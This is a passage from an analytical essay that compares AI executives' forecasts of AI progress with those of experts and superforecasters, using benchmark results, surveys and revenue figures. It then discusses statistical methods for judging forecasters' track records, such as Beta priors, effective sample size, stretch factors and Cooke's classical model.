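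| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, 2026 | November–December 2025 | 14% | – | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |

On FrontierMath, the experts' forecast for the end of 2025 was only somewhat low. The actual score was 40.7%, and a typical expert had given about a one in four chance of a score above 41%. Their forecasts for later years were much further off. A typical expert gave only a one in four chance that AI would pass 93% by the end of 2030, and it did so more than four years earlier.

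Todd blames two mistakes for his own low forecasts. He hedged between the faster progress that began in 2024 and a return to the older trend, but the faster trend continued. He also thought in percentage points, although at low scores a rise from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. On FrontierMath, for example, the best score rose from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year, then to 94% by September 2026. Each rise took eight or nine months and slightly more than doubled the score. Someone who expected the second rise to add as many points as the first would have forecast 62%.

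The LiveCodeBench forecast failed almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the experts' median for 2030, soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025. Todd puts the score at 53% by the end of that month. But the test is coarse. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and the best earlier models one each. The experts' 14% therefore amounted to about two problems.

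The experts have not clearly been wrong yet on METR's measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3 to 4 hours for all three groups, when the best model stood at 1.5 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was just short of the experts' median, with more than seven months of the year left. Todd forecast 6 hours and thinks that figure is on track.

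Outsiders also underestimated how much people would use AI and pay for it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%. They were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd may prove too optimistic about revenue, since his median forecast for the leading companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion.

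Some LEAP panelists cited the executives' misses as a reason to expect slow progress. One called Amodei's forecast about code "a fantastic dud", and another recalled how long Musk had been promising self-driving cars. Both had a point about those claims, but the panel as a whole underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, so forecasters who discount executives' claims can easily go too far.

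### The Millennium Prize problem

The largest error was about mathematics. Todd cites a survey, begun in December 2024, of over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came 21 months after the survey began instead of about 30 years, a stretch factor of roughly 0.06.

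AI researchers have not always been so inaccurate. In the survey's first edition, 352 of them forecast 32 milestones. After ChatGPT appeared six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged the results "just right" overall. The 2022 edition did worse. Researchers expected AI to take years to be able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

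The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts about a Millennium problem that LEAP's panel made much closer to the event. The 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered by 15 September 2025, less than a year before the proof. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, and the other groups gave similar figures. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. A 10% forecast for something that happens has a squared error of 0.81, the same as Musk's missed "probably" if a scorer reads it as 90%.

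The experts disagreed widely, partly about how far to trust an executive. In January 2025 Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and would do it within "a year or year and a half". Murphy and colleagues found that panelists with high forecasts often treated this as strong evidence, while those with low forecasts mostly did not mention it or dismissed what companies say. One expert preferred the view of the institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

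Strictly, Hassabis's claim was a miss, because his window closed in July 2026 and it was OpenAI that solved the problem, in September. But he was right that AI was close to solving it, and he missed the date by only about two months, a stretch factor of 1.1 from the end of his window. Panelists who gave his claim a lot of weight did better than those who ignored it. Schmidt's forecast of world-class AI mathematicians met similar disbelief, and Todd recalls that Marcus called it "pure fantasy", but it was also close.

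### The tournament of 2022

Outsiders were underestimating AI before the current boom. From June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about threats to humanity in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four of them measured AI progress. For those four, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had put on the actual outcome.

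| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Result on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Result on MMLU (questions across many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Result on QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' average forecast was 9.7% and the experts' was 24.6%. Both groups thought an Olympiad gold medal very unlikely, but the experts gave it almost four times the probability and so scored about 1.9 bits better on that question. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* notes that the experts had expected the gold medal in 2030. The medal took about three years instead of eight.

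The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about technology does not explain these results. For example, experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' larger errors on AI reflect a weakness in that subject.

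Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, where such a rule does well. In an earlier analysis, Open Philanthropy also found that forecasters in a cash-prize tournament on the prediction site Metaculus had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

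### Outside forecasts that came closer

A survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, did much better for 2025. Its 421 respondents answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes at the end of 2025.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Figure at the time | Median | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
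| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 0.60, later 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

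These forecasters were mostly people who followed AI closely. AI Digest recruited them through X, its newsletter and its own contacts. About three-quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Within the survey, this optimism was not clearly linked to accuracy. Those who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could be chance.

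Timing helped the respondents more, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that by the end of 2024, with a year still to go, the best score had already passed the median forecast from before the announcement. Forecasts submitted after the announcement therefore did much to make the overall median of 40% accurate.

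LEAP's experts answered the same question about half a year later and did worse, apparently because they started from a lower score. LEAP told them the best score was 19%, which was Epoch AI's own measurement of a different model, and their median forecast of 31% was 1.6 times that. AI Digest's forecasters expected a similar proportional rise, but they started from o3's score of 24%, and their median forecast, 1.7 times that score, was right.

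Old figures also explain part of AI Digest's two worst results. The survey gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, a test of hacking, but a US government institute had already measured 45%, which accounts for half of the 20-point error. Respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, and some did not extend the trend at all. For revenue, the survey used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI calculates that the correct starting total was about $6.4 billion and that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling would have given only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. An executive would have known the current figure, so some of the outsiders' errors came from lacking information that company leaders had.

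The closest of the bolder forecasts is probably *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and improves very rapidly. Todd reports that events have moved at 70–90% of its pace, so they have taken about 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as it predicted. That estimate comes from the scenario's own authors, who have an interest in the result. The path they described was the one they thought most likely, which was earlier than their median date. Even this scenario was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

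### Whether insiders underpredicted too

If people inside the companies had also underestimated progress, their misses would look more like ordinary errors in both directions and less like a habit of exaggeration. Few dated forecasts show them doing so. The clearest example is OpenAI's forecast about significant discoveries, since the Navier–Stokes proof came more than a year earlier than predicted.

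LEAP offers some evidence about how well staff forecast. Murphy and colleagues compared forecasts by computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry on every question with a clear link to AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a significant difference, about as many as chance would produce. People in industry therefore seem to have underestimated the outcomes by as much as everyone else, including on the Millennium problem. However, "industry" covers more than the leading laboratories, and the groups are small enough that real differences could go undetected. Employees' forecasts are also weak evidence about their chief executives.

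OpenAI's revenue forecast is harder to judge. In September 2024 the company projected revenue of $11.6 billion for 2025. Its annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024, so with steady growth the projection implied an annualized figure of roughly $17.7 billion by the end of 2025. That is more than AI Digest's median respondent expected from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined. The combined outcome of $30.4 billion does not show whether OpenAI was too cautious about its own share, but outsiders who accepted its projection would have come closer to that total than the median respondent did.

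There is no equally clear case for coding or computing power. The best-known executive forecast about coding, Amodei's, was too early. Hassabis and Altman have both become more optimistic since 2025, which suggests that progress surprised them, but their earlier forecasts have not yet been proven wrong. The public record may also be missing some cautious forecasts, since bold ones attract more attention. The available record supports the view that executives were often closer than outsiders, but only weakly supports the view that they expected too little.

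### Why a benchmark score is not an AGI date

The outsiders' errors were mostly about test scores and revenue, while most of the executives' open claims are about AGI. A forecaster can be badly wrong about scores and revenue and still be right about AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Erdil expects AGI to take decades, largely because he thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close it is, and not because he expects scores to rise slowly, so rising scores alone can't settle a disagreement like theirs.

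Benchmarks also leave out much of what makes work difficult. RE-Bench tests machine-learning research, but its problems are self-contained and give quick feedback. A real research project can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Epoch AI therefore does not take a high score to mean that AI could do actual machine-learning research.

Forecasts of AGI vary a great deal with the definition, even when the same people make them. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI". To count, a single system had to pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to expose it as a machine. A survey after the tournament defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally deep transformation, and superforecasters gave that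 only a 13% chance by 2070. Their answers also varied with the wording of the question. About 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed with the statement that it would arrive within 50 years.

LEAP has a similar problem when it compares its panel with company leaders. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that the leaders' claims do not match its questions directly. The closest is a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, in which AI equals or surpasses the best humans in most fields and robots can do many household tasks in any home. The paper describes the average expert as giving this a 23% chance. But the survey asked experts to predict what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose that scenario as the best description of events. An expert who thought the scenario very unlikely could still expect some colleagues to choose it. The Forecasting Research Institute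 changed the wording in its report after readers objected in a discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel has since raised its expectations slightly. In spring 2026 LEAP repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040, measured on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Experts who answered both times raised their forecasts by an average of 0.2 levels in nine months, and superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39. They may be reacting too slowly again, or they may think the benchmarks measure only part of what matters. LEAP's experts still put AGI at around 2050, even though AI had already exceeded several of their other forecasts.

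A forecaster should therefore count the benchmark errors heavily against these groups' forecasts of next year's scores, but much less against their AGI dates.

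## How much a handful of misses can show

### One hit in five

By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's scorecard had one hit among five settled forecasts, a hit rate of 20%. A second hit among the five would have doubled that rate. A forecaster can start with a belief about the hit rate, called a prior, and work out how far the five results should move it.

A common choice of prior is the Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads probability over every possible hit rate from 0 to 100%. Its mean is a ÷ (a + b). Updating it takes only addition, because each hit adds 1 to a and each miss adds 1 to b. Beta(2, 2) suits someone who expects about half of the claims to come true but is very unsure. After one hit and four misses it becomes

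Beta(2 + 1, 2 + 4) = Beta(3, 6), with a mean of 3 ÷ 9, or one third.

The 95% interval runs from 9% to 65%, so someone who started with this prior still can't tell whether such claims nearly always fail or usually come true. The estimate also depends on the prior. It would be 29% instead of 33% for someone who started with Beta(1, 1), which treats every hit rate as equally likely.

The calculation assumes that every result is clearly a hit or a miss, that all the claims had the same chance of coming true, that one failure doesn't make another more likely, and that the five are a fair sample of the claims people made. None of these assumptions holds exactly. For example, the scorecard mixes executives with researchers, and its one hit came from Yudkowsky. Counting only the three executives' claims, all misses, would move a Beta(2, 2) prior to a mean of 29%.

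Musk has a much longer record. *How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, by Greenberg and M., found 43 of his predictions whose deadlines had passed, of which seven, or 16%, had come true on time. In 2024 Musk wrote that he generally aims for a date he has even odds of meeting, so that half of his predictions are late and half early. If that were so, and the predictions were independent, the chance of seven or fewer hits in 43 would be about one in 220,000. The chance of one hit or none in five would be 19%, so five claims are too few to show that a speaker falls short of even odds, though 43 are enough. But only one of the 43 was about AI, and 27 were about Tesla or SpaceX.

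Musk's hit rate has also changed over time, so his 15-year average is a poor guide to how reliable his current claims are. NDTV's *Elon Musk set 602 business goals in 15 years* summarises a New York Times analysis which found that he met almost three-quarters of the goals he set in 2015, but fewer than half of those he set in 2020.

### Claims that fail for the same reason

Several claims can fail for the same reason. If AI agents turn out to be unreliable outside coding, every claim that depends on their reliability there fails, and a forecaster who counts each failure separately counts the same fact several times.

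Statisticians deal with this by working out how many independent claims would be as informative. Suppose n claims each have the same variance, σ², and every pair has a correlation of r. The variance of their average is

(σ² ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of m independent claims has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

Five claims with a correlation of r = 0.5 count as 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, independent claims. If each claim has an even chance of coming true, a correlation of 0.5 means any two turn out the same way 75% of the time, compared with 50% for independent claims. Nobody seems to have measured r for executives' claims, so 0.5 is only a guess. At r = 0.2, the five would count as about 2.8.

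Medical researchers use this formula routinely. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) describes a trial in which four doctors each recruited 32 patients. Patients of the same doctor tend to resemble each other, and even a correlation of 0.017 meant that the 128 patients provided only as much information as 84 independent ones. A journal rejected the study partly because the trial had a 61% chance of detecting the expected effect, not the 80% its author had planned for.

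Adding more claims of the same kind helps little. m can't exceed 1 ÷ r however large n becomes, so with r = 0.5 even a thousand claims are worth less than two independent ones. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) called such upper limits "remarkably low". The business school magazine INSEAD Knowledge suggests that ten similar experts may provide as much information as two or three independent ones, which in this formula implies a correlation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4.

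A rough way to apply the correction is to divide the hits and misses by the same number. Dividing one hit and four misses by three gives 0.33 hits and 1.33 misses. This raises the mean from 33% to 41% and widens the 95% interval to 9–80%.

The effective sample shrinks even more for Musk's 43 predictions, because 17 of them are about Tesla or cars and ten are about SpaceX. Greenberg and M. sort the predictions into nine topics, an average of 4.8 each. If r = 0.5 within each topic and zero between topics, the clustering formula gives an effective sample of about 15 using that average. But Lynn and Gabler, who trace the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish, warn that it can be a poor approximation when the groups differ in size. Accounting for the actual group sizes reduces the effective sample to about eight.

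For comparison, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The table uses a Beta(2, 2) prior each time and counts partial hits as misses.

| Record | Effective number of claims | Mean hit rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No claims yet | 0 | 50% | 9–91% |
| One hit in five, r = 0.5 | 1.7 | 41% | 9–80% |
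| One hit in five, independent | 5 | 33% | 9–65% |
| Musk, 7 in 43, r = 0.5 within topics | 7.6 | 28% | 7–56% |
| Musk, 7 in 43, independent | 43 | 19% | 9–31% |
| State of AI Report, 33 in 69, independent | 69 | 48% | 37–59% |

The correction applies to hits as well, so the executives' three successes in mathematics and discovery should count as little more than one.

### Two months late and ten years late

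A tally of hits and misses doesn't record how late each milestone was. If two executives have each missed five deadlines, one by two months every time and the other by ten years, both end up with Beta(2, 7) and an estimated hit rate of 22%. But if each now says "in three years", a forecaster should expect the first executive's milestone in a little over three years and the second's in perhaps 13.

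Stretch factors keep this information, and five of the claims already discussed have a usable one. Each is measured from the end of the window the speaker gave. Amodei's factor is the middle of the range that follows from Greenblatt's forecast.

| Claim | Time allowed | Stretch factor | Median of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automated research intern | 11 months | 1.0 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
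| Hassabis: AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | 18 months | 1.1 | 1.35 to 1.6 |
| Schmidt: world-class AI mathematicians | 12 months | 1.2 | 1.3 to 1.55 |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human | 21 months | At least 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 6 months | About 2 | 1.15 |

The median of all five is 1.2. Musk's milestone has not arrived, so its stretch factor could be anything from 1.5 upwards. Statisticians call a case like this censored. Leaving it out would be a mistake because that removes one of the worst delays, and so would treating the milestone as if it had arrived today, because that assumes the shortest delay still possible. The median stays at 1.2 whenever the milestone arrives, since Musk's factor is already above that. But the mean would be 1.36 if the milestone arrived now, 1.66 if it arrived in July 2029 (a stretch factor of 3) and 2.26 if it took until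 October 2034 (a factor of 6).

The last column shows the median without each claim. Dropping Musk's or Amodei's claim lowers it to 1.15, while dropping OpenAI's intern claim could raise it to 1.6. For a three-year claim, those medians give about three and a half years and almost five. A forecaster could reasonably leave out the intern claim because OpenAI graded itself, and would then reach a noticeably later date.

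With more cases, the usual tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which comes from studies of patient survival. It includes an unfinished case up to the delay reached so far, then removes it without counting it as finished. New Space Economy (2026), a trade site, applied it to SpaceX. Seven new kinds of flight hardware had a median stretch factor of 3.09, and including Musk's overdue Mars targets raised that to 3.19. The site gives a delay of 41 months for one of the seven, the Dragon capsule's demonstration flight to the space station, but its own dates imply 32. Correcting this leaves the 3.09 unchanged.

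All of this assumes that the milestone will eventually arrive. New Space Economy counts all eight of SpaceX's flight hardware commitments as eventually met, but none of Musk's five Mars targets, some of which the company dropped. A stretch factor produces a date even for a goal that nobody is pursuing any more. Forecasters should therefore estimate two things separately: the chance that a milestone ever arrives, and how late it will be if it does.

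The site also records a redefined goal as a new entry and leaves the original one open. Forecasters should treat AGI claims the same way. If a company declares that it has reached AGI under a looser definition, that settles a claim about the looser definition, but the older, stricter claims remain open.

### Which claims have had time to fail

Even a perfect statistical method would give a biased answer from the current record, because by the end of 2026 only claims with dates before 2027 can have failed. Suppose ten people predict that AGI will arrive in 2025, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2032 and 2033, and it arrives during 2029, their median date. Their record is no hits and two misses at the end of 2026, and no hits and four misses at the end of 2028. Forecasters can see only after AGI arrives that six of the ten were right to expect it by the date they gave, and that the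 group as a whole was not biased.

This affects real lists too. In the collection that Taylor posted as jessicata, about two-thirds of the predictions made in 2025 have dates of 2027 or later. The third that has settled contains the boldest forecasts of large changes, so it makes forecasters in general look more over-optimistic than they are. The bias is smaller for a claim as aggressive as the settled ones. Musk set his latest deadline 16 months ahead, so a record of missed one- and two-year deadlines is a fair comparison for him, but much less fair for someone who predicted 2030 in 2025 and hasn't changed the date.

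One remedy is to group forecasts by milestone. Once a milestone has been reached, every forecast of its date can be scored, including those that named dates decades away. For example, the researchers who expected a Millennium-type result in about 2054 turned out to have the largest error of all. Until a milestone is reached, only forecasts whose dates have passed can be shown to be wrong.

People who compile lists of predictions add their own bias. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists 44 claims by 30 people, including six by Musk. It includes only misses by design, so it can't be used to estimate a hit rate. A milder preference for misses can also distort the rate considerably. Suppose an executive makes 40 claims and gets half of them right, but a list-maker records all 20 misses and only five of the hits, because a forecast that came true is rarely news.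 The list then shows five hits in 25, or one in five, which is the same rate as the scorecard's. Greenberg and M. searched for both hits and misses, but concede that their own data may have this bias, because journalists may report Musk's errors and ignore his successes.

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* explains why bold claims get recorded. People are more likely to voice an opinion that others don't share, and books and articles about a milestone that seems close are more worrying and so more interesting. People who collect predictions can also overlook claims that something will not happen. In a well-known bet with Ray Kurzweil, Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. An early database of predictions included Kurzweil's side but not Kapor's.

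AI Impacts compared public statements with surveys and estimates that these effects make the statements less than a decade too early at the median. Its companion page, *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, argues that optimists are also more likely to enter the field, and finds that people working on AGI gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers. Both gaps compare one group of forecasters with another, so neither measures error. Surveyed researchers have recently been too late by far more than the executives were too early.

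Some selection works in the executives' favour. Companies publicise the goals they reach, and they can choose goals largely under their control, as OpenAI did with its research intern. Vague claims also tend to go unscored. Of the 602 goals in the New York Times analysis, Musk met 19% on time and 35% late or never, while 33% were impossible to verify and 13% were not yet due. His on-time rate among the checkable goals was therefore 19 ÷ 54, or 35%. If he missed all the unverifiable goals, his rate for everything that fell due was 22%, and if he met them all it was 60%. That range depends entirely on how one counts the unverifiable goals, so a larger sample would not narrow it.

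For the AI claims, the biases that make executives look worse are probably stronger than those that make them look better, though nobody knows by how much. This is because the best-known scorecards were designed to collect attention-grabbing predictions and can't yet include those with later deadlines.

### From six months to three years

Most of the settled claims allowed less than two years, while several of the open ones allow two or three. To use the settled claims to judge the open ones, a forecaster has to decide whether delays are a fixed length or grow with the time a claim allows. Todd's rule that six months means six to 18 can be read as a delay of up to a year or as up to triple the stated time.

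| Time the claim allows | Latest arrival if the delay is fixed | Latest arrival if the time is multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 3 years | 4 years | 9 years |
| 5 years | 6 years | 15 years |

A three-year claim made in October 2026 could therefore slip to October 2030 or to October 2035. Collecting more six-month claims would not help forecasters choose between the two rules, because both give the same answer at six months.

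Delays could plausibly be either fixed or proportional to a project's length. If a speaker judges the pace of research correctly but forgets a step, such as safety testing before a release, the step adds about the same delay to a short project as to a long one. If they think research moves twice as fast as it does, the project takes twice as long as they predicted. Many projects probably have both problems, so correcting the estimate means both multiplying it and adding some months.

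The five AI claims with stretch factors don't show whether longer timelines come with longer delays. Musk's claim had the longest timeline and the longest delay, at least 11 months. But Amodei's had the shortest timeline and was about six months late, while the three in between were at most three months late. None of the five timelines was longer than 21 months, so any figure for a three-year claim is an extrapolation.

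New Space Economy tested the patterns on eight SpaceX milestones, with times in years:

- Multiplying: actual time = 2.53 × announced time, with a typical error of 0.96 years
- Adding: actual time = announced time + 2.63, with a typical error of 1.12 years
- Both: actual time = 1.96 × announced time + 1.13, with a typical error of 0.82 years

For a three-year claim, these formulas give 7.6, 5.6 and 7.0 years. The combined formula fits the eight milestones best, but it also has an extra number to adjust. The site then refitted all three formulas on milestones that SpaceX announced before 2020 and used them to predict two later ones. This time adding a fixed delay did best, with a median error of six months, compared with ten for the combined formula and 13 for multiplying. Two test cases are far too few to tell which formula is best, but the change in ranking shows that a good fit to eight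 points is weak evidence that a formula will predict well.

These figures are for rockets, and the site warns against using them for software. Grok 3, a model from Musk's xAI, has a stretch factor of 2.2 but was only about two months late, because Musk announced it shortly before it was due. The site suggests adding two or three months to any software date, based on that one model. But its next example, Grok 5, was due at the end of 2025 and was still unreleased on 1 June 2026, five months later.

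Without better evidence, a forecaster should keep considering both rules for the longer claims. Giving each an even chance is crude, but more honest than picking one and reporting a single corrected date.

### Dates that keep receding

Some forecasts put human-level AI about the same number of years away, whenever they are made. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, a prediction that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) quotes as a reason for caution about timelines. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of human-level AI, the earliest from the 1950s. Of the 62 by experts, 21 put it 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 by non-experts. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

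*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a tendency to put AGI about two decades away "regardless of when asked". That overstates the data, since two-thirds of the experts chose some other interval, and Armstrong and Sotala call the experts' pattern weak evidence. Musk shows a clearer pattern, with a much shorter interval. Since 2024 he has mostly said that AI smarter than any human is one or two years away.

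A predicted date tells a forecaster little about timing if the speaker is about as likely to give it whether or not AGI is near. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a certain speaker will say "the end of next year" if AGI is less than three years away, and the same chance if it is three or more years away. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, so hearing the claim should not change the forecast. Past misses should reduce the weight of a new claim for a similar reason. Each time a speaker wrongly said "next year", the forecaster gained a reason to expect the same claim from them when it is false.

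By contrast, suppose a second speaker moves their date at least a year earlier, and the probability of that is 30% if AGI is near and 15% if it is not. The move doubles the odds that AGI is near, so a forecaster who had put the chance of AGI within three years at 20% should raise it to 33%. Hassabis's recent dates fit this description, though the size of the change depends on the starting point. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists him at about 50% by 2030, and his October range is a much smaller step from there than from his old range of five to ten years. The change would also be weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1, if he shortened his dates mainly because his rivals had.

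An executive could fairly reply that moving a date back is what an honest person does when a milestone fails to arrive. That is true, but how far the date should move depends on what they believed:

- Someone who thinks the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years has a median date five years away. After a year without it, nine years remain and the median is four and a half years away, so the date has moved back by six months.
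- Someone who is sure that the chance is 50% every year has a median wait of one year. After a failed year the wait is still one year, so the date has moved back by a year.
- Someone who has no idea what the yearly chance is, and starts by considering every value equally likely, also has a median wait of one year. But the failed year suggests that the chance is low. The median wait rises to two years, and the date moves back by two.

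Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains researcher Tom Davidson's more careful version of the third approach. He treated each year without AGI as a failed trial that lowers the chance for the next, and his central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. His method deliberately uses very little evidence about AI itself. An executive who has seen strong results during the year could reasonably let them offset the failed trial and still predict that AGI is the same number of years away.

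A forecaster can honestly push a date back by a year each year, but each delay makes the new date harder to believe. If each date has an even chance of being met, the chance of two misses in a row is one in four, and the chance of four is one in 16. Musk has missed one of his dates for AI and will almost certainly miss a second within weeks, but two misses are not yet strong evidence of a habit. His dates for sending an uncrewed ship to Mars are stronger evidence, because they moved from 2018 to 2022, 2024 and 2026. New Space Economy argues that the number of times a date has changed often predicts more than the original date does. However, it bases this on only three programmes, and one of them, SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, did fly in 2018 after several postponements.

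Observers who look only at milestones that haven't arrived will see predicted dates move back even when every speaker was unbiased. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that someone who follows Bayes' rule shouldn't be able to predict which way their own opinion will move. If Musk can foresee that he will name a later date next year, he should name it now. But the rule averages over everything that might happen, including the milestone's arrival, after which there is no date left to move. One reader of the essay adds that repeated moves in one direction can be rational when people are learning about a process that itself changes slowly, and cites financial markets' forecasts of interest rates.

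However, a predicted date that keeps moving back is no more useful when the speaker is honest. Someone who sincerely believes every year that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the next year will keep saying "next year" until it arrives, whether that takes one year or twenty. A forecaster learns what the speaker believes from the first statement, but almost nothing from later ones unless the speaker also explains what has changed.

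## Research on weighting forecasters by their past accuracy

Giving more weight to people who have been right before helps only if their accuracy lasts and their record is long enough to show it. Researchers have tested the idea mainly on panels of scientists estimating unknown quantities and in tournaments where thousands of volunteers forecast world events.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known method for panels is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s. Analysts use it when data can't answer a question, such as whether Asian carp will become established in Lake Erie. It has five steps:

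1. The analyst writes seed questions. These come from the experts' own field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the analyst does or soon will. For each one, an expert usually gives a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile, and so is 90% sure that the true value lies between the outer two.
2. The analyst works out a calibration score. If an expert's probabilities are right, about 5% of true values should fall below the lowest number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. The score is the chance that someone whose probabilities were exactly right would do at least this badly through bad luck.
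3. An information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, compared with a background range that covers everybody's answers.
4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight.
5. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions.

For n seed questions, let sᵢ be the share of true values that fell in each of the four ranges and pᵢ the share that should have (5%, 45%, 45% and 5%). The calibration score is the chance that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds

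2n × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ).

The information score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the background range that each of the expert's ranges takes up. Here are two invented experts who each answered ten seed questions:

| | Cautious expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True values outside the 90% range | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Width of the 90% range | Half the background range | A tenth of it |
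| Information score | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.30 | 0.003 |

The overconfident expert is almost five times as informative, but the cautious expert's calibration score is about 460 times as high, so the cautious expert gets 99% of the weight even before the cut-off. Calibration gaps in real panels can be far larger. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, in which the best expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's. *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, also by Colson and Cooke, reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate.

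The panels had between four and 21 experts and used seven to 17 seed questions, most often ten. Colson and Cooke give no formal minimum, but they found that an expert's weight varied widely until the calculation included about 70% of a study's seed questions. That is seven questions in a typical ten-question study, so about ten seems a sensible working requirement.

### Performance weights against equal weights

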